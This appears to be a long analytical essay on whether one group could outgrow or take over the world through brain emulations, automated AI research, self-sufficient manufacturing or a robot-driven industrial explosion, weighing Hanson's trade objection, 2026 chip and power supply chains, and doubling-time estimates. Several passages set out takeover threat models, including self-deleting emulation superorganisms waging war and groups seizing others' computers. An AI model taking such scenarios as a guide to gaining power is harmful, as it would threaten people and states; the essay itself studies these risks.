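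Hanson's 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, develops his picture of a competitive emulation economy. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* notes that it covers everything from the size of the emulations' cities to their taste in music. A reviewer for Econlib (2016), an economics website, admired Hanson and was willing to accept the technology as a premise, but thought the book did not reason from it rigorously. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects to Hanson's habit of predicting the next economy from trends in earlier ones. It argues that the same method could be used to forecast business conditions ten years after a 100-megaton bomb exploded, but only by assuming that an economy would still exist.

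### Copies that sacrifice themselves

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) later asked what kind of emulation would do best in such an economy. He predicted "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group.

An emulation that does not mind deletion can work in ways that others would refuse. Its employer could save a copy when it was most alert, start a new copy from that state for each short task, and delete each one when it finished. None would work long enough to get tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take under an hour. A group could also teach a million copies by different methods, keep the best pupil as the template for the next generation, and delete the others.

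Competition would then favour these groups. If wages fall to the cost of computing, even a modestly more productive group can outbid others for computers, and emulations that insist on their own survival can no longer afford to run. A country could forbid the practice, but Shulman thought economies might double every few weeks, in which case a country that allowed it could soon outgrow the rest.

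He did not expect willing candidates to be rare. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. A soldier who would die for her country once might also do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life.

Such groups might find conquest easier. Shulman imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other in a surprise attack but would lose 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation. That loss would be a catastrophe for ordinary people, but for a superorganism it might be little worse than the deletions of a normal working day, because the superorganism could replace its lost members as it built new computers.

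If its industry had also shrunk to a tenth, the attacker would need 3.3 doublings to recover, or about ten weeks at three weeks per doubling. During that time a third power could attack it, a danger that Shulman's two-power example leaves out. A threat to destroy the entire group, including its backups, would still deter the attacker. So retaliation could still be useful, but it would have to be much more thorough.

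Shulman thought the same loyalty could make agreements easier to keep. Two distrustful governments could set up inspection teams that included copies from each side. The inspectors would work inside a secure computer program whose code both governments could check, and could go anywhere in either country. They could send only short public messages, which would let them report a violation but not smuggle out military secrets in code. After each inspection, the teams would return to their earlier saved state and forget what they had seen. Governments are reluctant to let ordinary inspectors into military bases partly because those inspectors cannot forget what they see. Shulman thought that enough agreements of this kind could join many superorganisms into a singleton without a war.

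### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, that species and human organisations tend to share values closely on a small scale, such as within a team or a firm, and much less across a nation or the world. Parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, and keeping their values the same takes a lot of effort. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly.

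He also thought that constantly deleting copies would slow innovation. Copies that work at different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If the group keeps a single copy that is fairly good at everything, that copy will lose to a specialist at each task.

Hanson thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the gains Shulman described. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with a certain sum and stop running when it can no longer pay for its computer, which would not require the copy to be devoted to a group. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from theft or enslavement by copies of somebody else. Hanson concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger loyal groups than people do, but he saw no reason to expect one that included everybody.

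This is a strong reply to the claim that superorganisms would take over the economy. It is weaker on war, because no court can enforce a contract between hostile states, and a group could be dangerous even if it were only an army or a police force staffed by loyal copies. Soldiers and inspectors also need to innovate less than engineers do, so returning them to a saved state every day would harm their work less.

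No one knows whether copies would be loyal. Hanson noted in 1994 that twins who grow up together differ more than twins raised apart, and that a person with a million copies might try even harder to be different. Shulman proposed addressing this by deleting the copies before they had time to change.

### Stolen computers

A group that has the best emulations but few computers could try to take over other people's machines. Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger of emulation was strongly connected to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep control of their machines, a group with a lead in software can run only as many emulated workers as it can pay for. If computing time is easy to steal, the group can fill the world's computers with copies of its emulations, and emulation is more likely to upset relations between states.

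Security also affects whether researchers should publish their work. Open publication makes it harder for one group to get far ahead if computers are secure, but if they are not, publication may give a working emulation to anyone able to break into enough machines. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favoured openness because they saw some reasons to think computers could be made secure. The Palisade experiment with AI agents is a reason to doubt this, although its targets were deliberately made easy to break into.

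### Where brain emulation stands

Nobody is close to emulating a person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains and are correcting errors in maps of young zebrafish brains. In Mineault's view, the fly demonstrations of 2026, which attracted a lot of attention, were not uploads.

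Scanning has become much cheaper. Mapping the first nervous system, that of a tiny worm, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so mapping one would cost about $8.6 trillion even at the zebrafish price. The real cost would probably be higher, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated.

Modelling is further behind. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but researchers cannot yet use it to work out how the neurons behave. They also need recordings of the living brain, and no method has captured every signal from more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once. Most models leave out the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

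Computing looks like less of an obstacle. A single graphics chip can simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, and large clusters have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, although with very simplified neurons. The AI industry is building far more computing capacity than neuroscientists would have bought for themselves. If this continues, modelling or scanning will probably arrive last. Salamon, in a talk based on joint work with Shulman (*Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*), also named computational neuroscience as the most likely bottleneck.

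That order is more worrying, but a complete surprise is unlikely. Researchers would probably emulate a fly, a fish and a mouse before a person, and their rivals would be watching. A scan that cost trillions of dollars, or even a hundredth as much, would also be hard to keep secret.

### How far AI now plays the same part

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 post, argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. If that is right, Yudkowsky's example matters mainly for what it suggests about AI that does research.

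Developers already use AI models much as Shulman imagined employers using emulations. They start as many copies as they need from the same saved state and shut them down when the task is done. They can also train the next model on records of what the copies did. This is one way to combine what copies learn on separate tasks, something Hanson thought would be difficult for emulations.

AI also does part of AI research. Cotra thought this research might already be able to continue, at least to some degree, without people, but that is far from AI doing all of it as well as people do.

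AI agents that can complete half of a developer's research tasks without help do not make research twice as fast. If a project needs five tasks in a row and the agents have a 50 percent chance of completing each one, they will complete all five without help only about 3 percent of the time. People still have to choose the tasks, check the results and repair the failures. It also matters which tasks the agents can do. In Shulman's model, one of the most valuable would be writing more efficient code for running trained models, because the same chips could then run more copies. Agents that were good at other research but poor at this would multiply more slowly.

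AI development differs from brain emulation in several ways. An emulated engineer would have all of the engineer's skills from the start, whereas AI has acquired research skills one at a time. Two developers whose agents could complete 50 and 45 percent of their tasks would be much closer than a team with a sane emulation and a team whose emulations have seizures. AI developers are also short of chips, which puts them nearer to the case in which computing power arrives last. Their researchers, human or AI, have to test new ideas in training runs that can take weeks, however fast the researchers think.

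Emulations and AI systems also differ in their motives. Salamon considered emulations relatively well understood, because they would start with human values. That might let a leader use its time well. If a country four years ahead could run emulations at 1,000 times human speed, the emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures. An AI's values come from its training, and its developers may not know what they are. The 2026 post doubts that emulations would be clearly more trustworthy than AI systems.

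Gradual progress could still end in something like Yudkowsky's threshold. Suppose AI does three-quarters of a research project almost instantly, and people take as long as before to do the rest. The project will finish four times as fast. If AI does 99 percent, the project will finish 100 times as fast, by the same arithmetic as closure. A developer that automates the last few percent before its rivals could therefore speed up much more than it did from all its earlier automation, until chips and training runs become the limit.

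## The objection from trade and specialisation

According to arguments for instability, dependence on suppliers holds competitors back, and any of them would gladly end it. Hanson instead sees this dependence as the source of modern wealth.

In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson points out that trade looks extravagant because factories assemble goods from parts made far away, using materials from somewhere else again. Firms pay for this transport because specialists who work near each other improve much faster than people who try to do everything. A competitor that cuts itself off from trade saves on transport but loses that faster improvement.

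A developer that cut itself off from trade would probably lose growth as well as income. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, and the work continues because a richer world can spend more on it. Hanson notes that when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

Better technology doesn't remove this handicap if everyone gets it. If a new machine makes both an isolated workshop and a trading workshop ten times as productive, the trading workshop stays ahead by the same factor. Technology can make self-sufficiency the better choice only if it helps isolated producers more than connected ones, or if only isolated producers can get it.

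Hanson also suggested why futurists overlook this. Living cells make most of what they need, and so did most small tribes until a few centuries ago. The worldwide division of labour is so recent that people have not adjusted to it, and Hanson thinks this is why they are so willing to restrict foreign trade. When futurists imagine a space colony or a nanofactory, they may be assuming that it could make most of what it needs, as those tribes did.

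Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Hanson accepted that a high degree of self-sufficiency is physically possible, but asked whether anyone would choose it. A self-sufficient colony in Antarctica would be easier to build than one in space, yet hardly anybody wants one. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about ordinary inventors in *Engelbart*, one of his posts in the 2008 debate, writing that a group with no realistic hope of beating the world "may as well join it". He and Hanson disagreed about whether any technology could give a small group that hope.

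In one of his examples, Hanson expected software to remain a collection of narrow programs for a long time, with people supplying the general knowledge. But a single language model now has a great deal of general knowledge. Developers of these models still depend on one of the most intricate supply chains in the world, so a product can be very general even if its maker is not at all self-sufficient.

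### Five assumptions behind the nanofactory

*Five Nanotech Social Scenarios* breaks the most radical picture of nanotechnology into five assumptions. Hanson adds them one at a time, starting with the most conservative:

| Assumption | What it means | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | Chemistry that works at a reasonable cost |
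| General-purpose plants | Plants that make many kinds of goods replace most specialised ones | Savings on design and retooling that outweigh the specialised plant's greater efficiency |
| Local production | Small plants in or near homes do most manufacturing | Plants that find and repair their own faults, almost without people |
| Idle capacity | Local plants mostly stand unused, as home computers do | Plants that are very fast and cheap |
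| Self-reproduction | A local plant can copy itself in much less than a year | A solution to a very hard design problem |

Evidence that a laboratory can place atoms precisely may do little to support the further assumption that a small plant could repair itself. In the essay on autarky, Hanson estimated that about 15 percent of GDP was spent on manufacturing, and about 5 percent on the machinery and other physical capital it used. Atomic precision alone might make that capital cheap, but saving most of the other manufacturing costs would also require automating the work, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors.

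General-purpose computers are the best precedent for the second assumption. They replaced most specialised signal processors, even though those were faster and used less energy, because mass production made the computers cheap and writing a program was easier than designing a new device. This does not show that general-purpose plants would replace specialised ones in making furniture or engines. A "general" plant might make most kinds of a single product, such as mattresses, and nothing else.

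If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones were, all five would hold about a third of the time. That estimate is slightly too low for the radical picture, because Hanson allowed that self-reproduction might itself be the way to get idle capacity. A state also does not need all five. Its mines, chip factories and robot plants could be a thousand kilometres apart and still collectively double. Local production matters much more to a small group that hopes to do everything on one site.

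Even the cost advantage that Hanson granted to the first owner of self-reproducing plants might not arrive suddenly. Its speed would depend on how long a plant took to copy itself, how far ahead the first group was, and whether that group had designs that made use of the cheaper production. If the number of plants doubled every six months, a group one month ahead would have only 12 percent more plants than its rival.

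### Automated production need not be local

Five days after the essay on autarky appeared in the debate, Hanson returned to the subject in *Whither Manufacturing?*. In the 1970s, many people expected everyone to share a few huge computers, because calculations were cheaper on big machines. They forgot how hard shared machines are to administer, and customers bought personal computers instead. Hanson thought people had overgeneralised from this case and now expected all production to become small and personal. He observed that computing was already becoming less local again.

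Where a factory goes depends on several costs. In bulk processing, output rises roughly with the volume of the equipment, while cost rises with its surface area. A plant with 1,000 times the capacity costs about 100 times as much, or a tenth as much per ton. But a few big plants have to ship their products further than many small ones, which can also deliver sooner and offer more variety.

Politics can favour either local or concentrated production. A government may want production at home to avoid depending on foreigners, but large plants are better placed to win subsidies. When patents give little protection, a firm may also prefer to sell parts and keep its production methods secret. Many manufacturers don't fully know how they achieve their quality, which makes their work hard to automate or move.

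Most of these considerations would remain if robots replaced every worker. Hanson suggested to Yudkowsky that different groups might each automate one part of production and ship the results to each other. A world of fully automated factories could then trade as much as the present one does. Full closure requires doing without both human workers and outside suppliers, and a competitor that no longer needed human workers could still stall if a foreign supplier stopped delivering.

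Yudkowsky did not object to most of this. He added that small blocks that could rearrange themselves on demand could meet many needs, which would make production more local and design more global.

### What it costs to make everything oneself

Countries have tried to replace imports with their own products, a policy known as import substitution. Cosma Shalizi's *Import Substitution Is a Harsh Mistress* (2021) applies the economics of this policy to space colonies. A colony that could survive the loss of Earth would need a small but complete industrial system. Its engineers would have to redesign nearly all of it, because machines on Earth rely on plentiful air and water and somewhere to dump heat.

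Designing a product costs about the same however few people buy it. If a product costs $1 billion to develop, 10 million customers can cover that at $100 each, but 10,000 customers would have to pay $100,000 each. The colony could spread the cost by exporting only if its goods were still cheaper than Earth's after adding the cost of shipping them through space.

Its goods would also be worse at first, since engineers improve products largely by making them. A small market might support only one producer in each industry, leaving no competitors to try different methods. Shalizi imagined leaders forcing the colonists through endless hardship to build monopolies that made inferior goods.

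An AI developer on Earth would have an easier time, because it could copy existing machines. But if it made chips only for itself, it would still have to recover the cost of a chip factory from a single customer. Cheap AI engineers would reduce the cost of design, and a thousand copies could try a thousand approaches. But the copies would still need equipment for physical tests, and a factory with a small output would give them less to learn from.

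### The AI supply chain in 2026

AI developers have plenty of money and face serious shortages, so they have more reason than most companies to try to become self-sufficient. But they rely on a few specialised suppliers.

Leading chipmakers print their most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and another 30 percent in 2028, or 69 percent in all, but in October 2026 it admitted that this would not be enough. The first phase of its new site will not be finished until 2029, according to The Korea Times' *ASML's strong orders ease fears* (2026).

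An AI chip also needs fast memory, which TSMC joins to the processor through advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the bottleneck. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the kind of memory that AI chips use. CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem* reports that SK Hynix had sold all its planned production for 2026, and that a new memory plant costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start up. SK Hynix expects demand to exceed capacity until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

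Processors were less of a constraint than packaging and memory. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production. The designers could get more processors by outbidding phone makers, whereas more memory required new factories.

Developers also had trouble getting power. Three companies dominate the market for gas turbines. Reuters' *AI power rush sends data centres hunting for used turbines* puts worldwide orders at more than 100 gigawatts, against production capacity of 60 to 70. American buyers wait six years on average, so some developers have turned to second-hand turbines and converted jet engines. Large transformers had an average lead time of 128 weeks in a 2025 survey, and only one American company makes the special steel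 for their cores, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*. Leaving the grid doesn't solve this, because off-grid power plants need many of the same scarce components, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*.

In 2026, memory was probably the tightest limit on making AI chips, and turbines and transformers limited how quickly developers could power them. The packaging shortage had eased. Lithography will affect how fast the memory and processor makers can expand over the next few years. This fits Hanson's view that competitors who share suppliers stay close together, since a developer that finds a better training method still has to wait for memory from the same suppliers as its rivals.

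But shortages also give customers a reason to take over their suppliers' work. Terafab, a joint venture of Elon Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX, plans to make both processors and memory. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'ın Terafab projesinden 40 milyar dolarlık ASML siparişi* reports that the venture wants to do lithography, packaging and testing on one site, and to make the masks that carry a chip's pattern there too. Terafab claims this could cut a design cycle of six to nine months to a few weeks. Yudkowsky gave much the same reason for expecting in-house production to speed up improvement.

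Terafab would still be far from self-sufficient. It may need as many as 100 of ASML's most advanced machines, at about $400 million each. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Terafab targets 1 million wafers a month after 2032* adds that Terafab is working with Intel to adopt its manufacturing processes, and has been asking Japanese toolmakers to deliver within months. The project could cost $119 billion, and Musk has called its dates "very aggressive". If it succeeds, its owners will depend less on TSMC and the memory makers and more on the companies that supply chip factories.

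Today's supply chain developed around human workers, so it is better evidence about the next few years than about an economy in which AI does the engineering and robots do the manual work. The main replies to Hanson are about that later economy.

### Trillions of operations and general-purpose machines

Yudkowsky argued that the more often a task has to be done, the stronger the case for automating it. Nobody could use a computer chip if every transistor needed a person to watch it, so engineers use as much energy as it takes to make the transistors reliable. A nanofactory would also carry out a huge number of operations, and it would be easier to automate than an ordinary factory because its parts would behave very regularly and no people would be walking around among them.

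Yudkowsky also thought that much of the benefit of automation comes when the last workers are replaced, because a company that automates one step among many still has to run at the speed of its workers and keep its personnel department. He nevertheless expected automation to increase gradually. Operators would look after larger and larger systems, and some plants would eventually have no operators.

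This argument gives good reason to think that companies would remove their last few workers. It does not show that they would stop trading, since one automated plant can buy parts from another. It therefore makes rivalry between large automated economies more plausible, but gives little reason to think that a small laboratory could overtake the world.

Yudkowsky's other reply compared trade in goods with computing. Specialised chips can do many computing tasks much faster than ordinary ones, and sending data costs almost nothing. Yet in 2008 a typical computer did its own work on a general-purpose processor and a graphics chip, without sending hard tasks to distant specialised chips. If computers gained so little from specialisation when transport was nearly free, nanofactories might also make things on the spot rather than trade for them. Yudkowsky admitted that this proved nothing. Hanson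 replied that computing and manufacturing had both had time to adapt to their circumstances, and that nobody knew how future circumstances would change them.

If this reply is right, a small group might still be able to take over, because one machine might replace a whole supply chain. But computing has since moved away from Yudkowsky's example. People now send many of their hardest tasks to remote data centres full of chips designed for AI. A chip that can run any program also cannot make another chip. A general-purpose machine would have to reproduce itself to free its owner from suppliers, and that is the hardest of Hanson's five assumptions.

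### Specialists who all work for one owner

A stronger reply is that specialisation creates wealth but doesn't require many independent owners. A tribe of thirty people can't support a thousand specialities, but a developer with enough chips could run millions of copies of an AI and train them for different jobs. The copies could then divide up the work much as a country's workers do, without buying anything from outsiders.

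Machines are harder to multiply than workers. An AI that knew everything ASML's engineers know would still need the factories and tools of ASML and its suppliers, or years to build replacements. Its owner would have to start with a large and varied stock of equipment, as well as mines, land and energy. The United States or China might have enough, perhaps with the help of allies. A laboratory with a few data centres would not, unless a self-sufficient industry turns out to be possible on a very small scale. Internal specialisation is therefore a much better argument for expecting a contest between large blocs than a takeover by a small group.

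A smaller group might do better by buying chips and reading other people's research while keeping its own discoveries secret. A company that did this might get well ahead in research, but it would still need its suppliers, and governments could still cut off its power.

How much isolation harms a bloc also depends on how fast the rest of the world is growing. Suppose a bloc stops trading and its output falls to a tenth. If its output then doubles every year and its rivals' output does too, it never regains its former share of world output. But if only this bloc has self-replicating industry, and the rest of the world still doubles its output every fifteen years, the bloc regains that share in about three and a half years. Hanson's objection is therefore strongest when rivals have similar technology. A bloc with a long lead depends less each year on trade with its much slower partners, because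 they cannot grow fast enough to keep supplying the same share of its needs.

### Embargoes and war

Hanson compared self-sufficiency with open trade, but a government may not have the option of open trade. In December 2024 alone, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks of fast memory to Chinese customers. New American export controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, according to Epoch AI. A domestic memory chip that costs three times as much as a Korean one is a good purchase only when the Korean one is unavailable. During the Second World War, Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal, although imported oil had been much cheaper in peacetime.

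A government may also pay for self-sufficiency before anyone has cut off its supplies. Suppose self-sufficiency would cost a country 5 percent of its income every year, and a year-long embargo would cost it half its income if it were unprepared. Self-sufficiency would then be worth buying if the chance of an embargo in any given year were above 10 percent. The threshold would be lower if an embargo might also cause the country to lose a war. Fears of this kind already affect policy. In August 2026, according to RAND, the White House declared a national emergency over threats to the power system from foreign-made electrical equipment, and linked the danger to rising demand from AI.

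This reply applies mainly to states and alliances, which have territory and can subsidise an expensive industry for decades. A company that paid three times the market price for its chips would lose customers to rivals that kept importing, unless a government covered the difference. The reply also doesn't depend on self-replication, since the United States and China could each build a complete chip industry that still employed hundreds of thousands of people, and each would have less to fear from the other's embargo.

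## Robot factories run by AI

Gubrud thought his arms race could start before nanotechnology arrived. He wrote in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that a fully automated production system is potentially self-replicating by definition, although ordinary factories would copy themselves much more slowly than molecular ones. In his view, people, not materials or technology, limit how much a country can manufacture and how fast it can develop weapons. Engineers need rest, and each one takes about twenty years to educate. A country whose AI could run its mines, factories and armies would not have that limit.

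This version of the argument does not depend on new physics. AI would direct robots to build more robots, along with the chips and power plants that the AI and robots depend on. Today's robots cannot do most of this work, but several researchers have estimated how fast such an economy could grow if robots could do it. The speed matters because Gubrud's fears about nanotechnology rested on replicators that double in minutes.

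### How quickly a robot pays for itself

The simplest estimates compare what a robot costs with what it earns. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, considers a robot that costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) Working around the clock, the robot does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes a robot that replaces a worker on $50,000 a year and brings its owner at least $250,000. On that basis, the number of robots could double in months, even if owners bought new ones only with the old ones' earnings.

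These figures apply only to the early robots. As robots multiply, the price of their labour will fall, and at $3 an hour the same robot would take more than a year to pay for itself. Buying another robot also requires a factory to build it, and the factory needs steel, machine tools and electricity.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also draws on biology, suggesting that if robots could copy themselves as fast as fruit flies do, industry as a whole might double at a similar speed. But fruit flies eat fruit and yeast, so other organisms have already made their sugars and proteins, much as a factory might import its most difficult parts. Algae are closer to self-sufficient, and the fastest double every couple of hours. However, *The AI industrial explosion part 4* points out that algae cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power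 an economy. Living things prove that fast copying is possible, but they are weak evidence of how long it would take to copy a steelworks.

### What the accounts of American industry imply

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a more thorough estimate that counts the factories' inputs as well as the robots. He uses input-output tables, in which the American government records what each industry buys from the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and military planners later used it to study how fast American industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

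An economy with a single product shows how the calculation works. Suppose machines worth $100 make $90 of goods a year. Materials use up $20 of that, and replacing worn-out machines takes $10. The remaining $60 can all become new machines, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.6 a year, and

doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate = 0.69 / 0.6 ≈ 1.2 years.

Binder does this for 398 industries at once and finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest together. That mix contains far more machinery, metal and construction than the present economy, and far fewer consumer goods. Real economies grow much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what is produced, and because extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them.

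*The AI industrial explosion part 1* applies the method to factories like today's, with robots and computers in place of people. It allows for poorer ores and for the time it takes to build things. Later posts in the series relax the assumption that production methods stay the same:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Today's methods, all output reinvested | 9 to 14 months |
| Today's methods, part of the output consumed | 15 to 26 months |
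| Existing or older methods, chosen for cheap robot labour | 4 to 8 months |
| Power supply alone, after decades of engineering | 10 days to a month |

The third row relies partly on returning to older ways of working. Since 1947 American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per ton of steel. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* argues that where robot labour is cheap, a mill with fifty workers and simple equipment could be better than one with five workers and a lot of machinery. Factories without people could also do without offices and driver's cabs.

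Several of these results agree with earlier work. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion*, which Forethought published in 2025, also estimated about a year for the first robot factories. The estimates share the assumption that AI and robots can do every necessary job, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion is possible but gave very little indication of how likely it is.

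The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that if every task is essential, the scarcest ones hold back the whole economy, however cheap the others become. Binder answers that if one task in twenty still needed a person, people freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twenty-fold. That argument works much less well if the remaining tasks need rare skills, for example if a former office worker can't quickly learn to repair a lithography machine.

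Chip production may also limit growth. A commenter on the first post in the series thought that making leading-edge chips would probably be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, but he acknowledged that the tables might hide a bottleneck inside a larger industry. This gap is serious because the tables record how much money an industry takes in, and a small industry that everyone depends on can take years to expand. For example, ASML's planned growth of 30 percent a year would double its capacity in about 2.6 years.

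### Getting there from today's economy

Even if suitable AI arrived tomorrow, the economy would not start doubling every year, because it has too few machine tools and hardly any robots. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* calculates how fast the United States could change over without lowering anyone's standard of living. Machinery and metal production would double within months, because both are small now. Energy production would need about four years for its first doubling and a little over two for the next. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

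That post compares its robot numbers with a 2025 study of suppliers by Epoch AI, which estimated that manufacturers might build 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. Production of more established kinds of robot had doubled every 10 to 16 months.

Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* divides the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots take over the work and copy themselves, and finally atomically precise manufacturing replaces ordinary factories. A country with many skilled workers and factories could therefore gain a good deal in the first phase, before self-replication begins.

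Some industries run by people already double in less than a year. According to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. US production of military aircraft also grew quickly during the Second World War, with yearly output rising about fivefold between 1941 and 1944.

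These cases show that an industry can expand very fast when cost is not a constraint, but neither industry was self-replicating. Aircraft makers took workers and metal from the car industry, and chip designers have outbid phone makers for processors. Part of the growth in computing power also comes from better chips rather than more of them. An industry that is a small share of the economy can grow for years by drawing resources from other industries, but the economy as a whole has no others to draw on. The nine-month figure is therefore a fair guide to how fast a favoured sector can grow now, but it is little help in estimating how fast the whole economy could grow.

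### Energy, land and time

Energy is probably the tightest physical limit. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and delivers 10 a day, it replaces that energy in ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot double in less than about seven days, even if nothing else limits its growth. Today's panels take about a year or more to replace the energy used to make them. Part 4 of Binder's series finds that replacing fossil fuels with present-day solar power would lengthen the shortest possible doubling time from 7 to 17 months.

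The ten-day figure in the table assumes an unbuilt solar panel design, a plastic film about as thin as the sheeting farmers lay over their fields. Engineers would design it to last one year instead of twenty-five, because in an economy that doubles every few weeks, year-old panels would be a tiny share of the total. The calculation covers only power and the factories that supply it. Robots and chips might well take longer to double because their supply chains are longer.

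Oil would run short early, since building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the reserves. Other minerals matter less because mining is only about 1 percent of American output, so even a large rise in its cost slows growth only slightly. Copper would become much harder to mine in an economy ten times the present size, but aluminium can replace it in most wiring and motors.

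Land sets a firmer limit. The world uses about 18 terawatts now, and solar panels on every piece of land could supply about 6,000, a little more than eight doublings. With nuclear power instead, the waste heat after seven doublings would warm the Earth slightly more than a doubling of carbon dioxide does. Solar panels add much less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. An industrial explosion on Earth could therefore be enormous, but at a doubling a year it could not last much longer than a decade without large gains in efficiency.

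Construction takes time as well. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. If *g* is the growth rate with no delay and *L* is the delay between making equipment and using it, the actual growth rate *r* satisfies

*r* = *g* · e^(−*rL*).

A six-month delay lengthens a doubling time of ten months to nearly 14, and a doubling time of one month to more than three, so delays matter most to the fastest forecasts. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) used a different model and found that slow investment would cut growth to roughly 60 percent of the simple estimate. That would lengthen a one-year doubling time to about 20 months, which is a significant slowdown but doesn't refute the forecasts of rapid growth.

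Governments could slow growth much more by refusing permits for mines, power lines or the robots themselves. Binder doubts that they would do so everywhere. If one American state forbids robot factories, the builders can move to a neighboring state, and if the United States forbids them, China may not. He adds that an economy of robot factories could be built almost anywhere, but that seems wrong for the early years, when only a few countries will have the best AI and the chips to run it. Those countries could then slow growth considerably if they all wanted to.

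### Whether one bloc could outgrow the rest

Suppose one bloc of countries produces a quarter of world output and the other produces three-quarters. If they grow equally fast, their shares stay the same.

Now suppose the smaller bloc doubles every year and the larger one every two years. After *t* years,

smaller bloc's output / larger bloc's output = (1/3) · 2^(*t*/2).

The two blocs have equal output when 2^(*t*/2) = 3, which happens after about 3.2 years. The faster bloc produces 90 percent of world output after 9.5 years and 99 percent after 16.4.

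The faster bloc overtakes the larger one only if the difference in growth rates lasts. If the larger bloc learns to double its output every year after one year of falling behind, its rival's share stops rising at 32 percent. Land is also a limit. When the faster bloc reaches 90 percent, it produces about 180 times as much as the whole world does now. If its energy use grew in proportion, its solar panels would cover more than half the land on Earth. It could become the larger economy without expanding beyond its borders, but it would probably need much better technology or other countries' territory to become far larger than everyone else.

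Forethought considers a world in which economies grow faster as they get larger. If two blocs start with 60 and 40 percent of output, rely only on themselves, and grow at rates proportional to their size, the larger one will have 86 percent by the time it has grown tenfold. A country with less than half of world output could not pull ahead this way alone, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a comparable gain would give the United States about 70 percent. Britain is a doubtful precedent for a country that is already the largest economy, because it started from a very small share. But the United States and its allies together already have more than half of world output.

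Forethought considers the spread of technology the best objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so an American AI company could earn a great deal by telling German workers how to build robots with German machines. If several AI companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the profit. The first robot factories, and the factories they built, would then be spread across many countries. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making very profitable sales.

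A commenter on Forethought's post expected fewer leaks once AI does the research. Designs may become harder to steal from data centres, but a foreign engineer can still buy a robot and take it apart. Forethought thinks ideology or security is the most likely reason for a bloc to withhold its technology, for instance by extending American export controls on AI chips.

A coalition's members also have to worry about each other. If 51 of 100 equal partners can cut off the other 49 and outgrow them, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who might end up among those 25 has a reason to refuse to join at the start. This problem should be worse for a loose alliance than for a single country, whose government can stop its regions from breaking away.

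A company would find it much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and equipment, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To match that in the nine months before rivals catch up in AI, the company would have to double its capital every month. If doubling took a year, it would need more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought doubted that capital could grow so fast immediately after AGI, but later added that it was more plausible if AI had already improved itself a great deal. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in, since the factories could make weapons.

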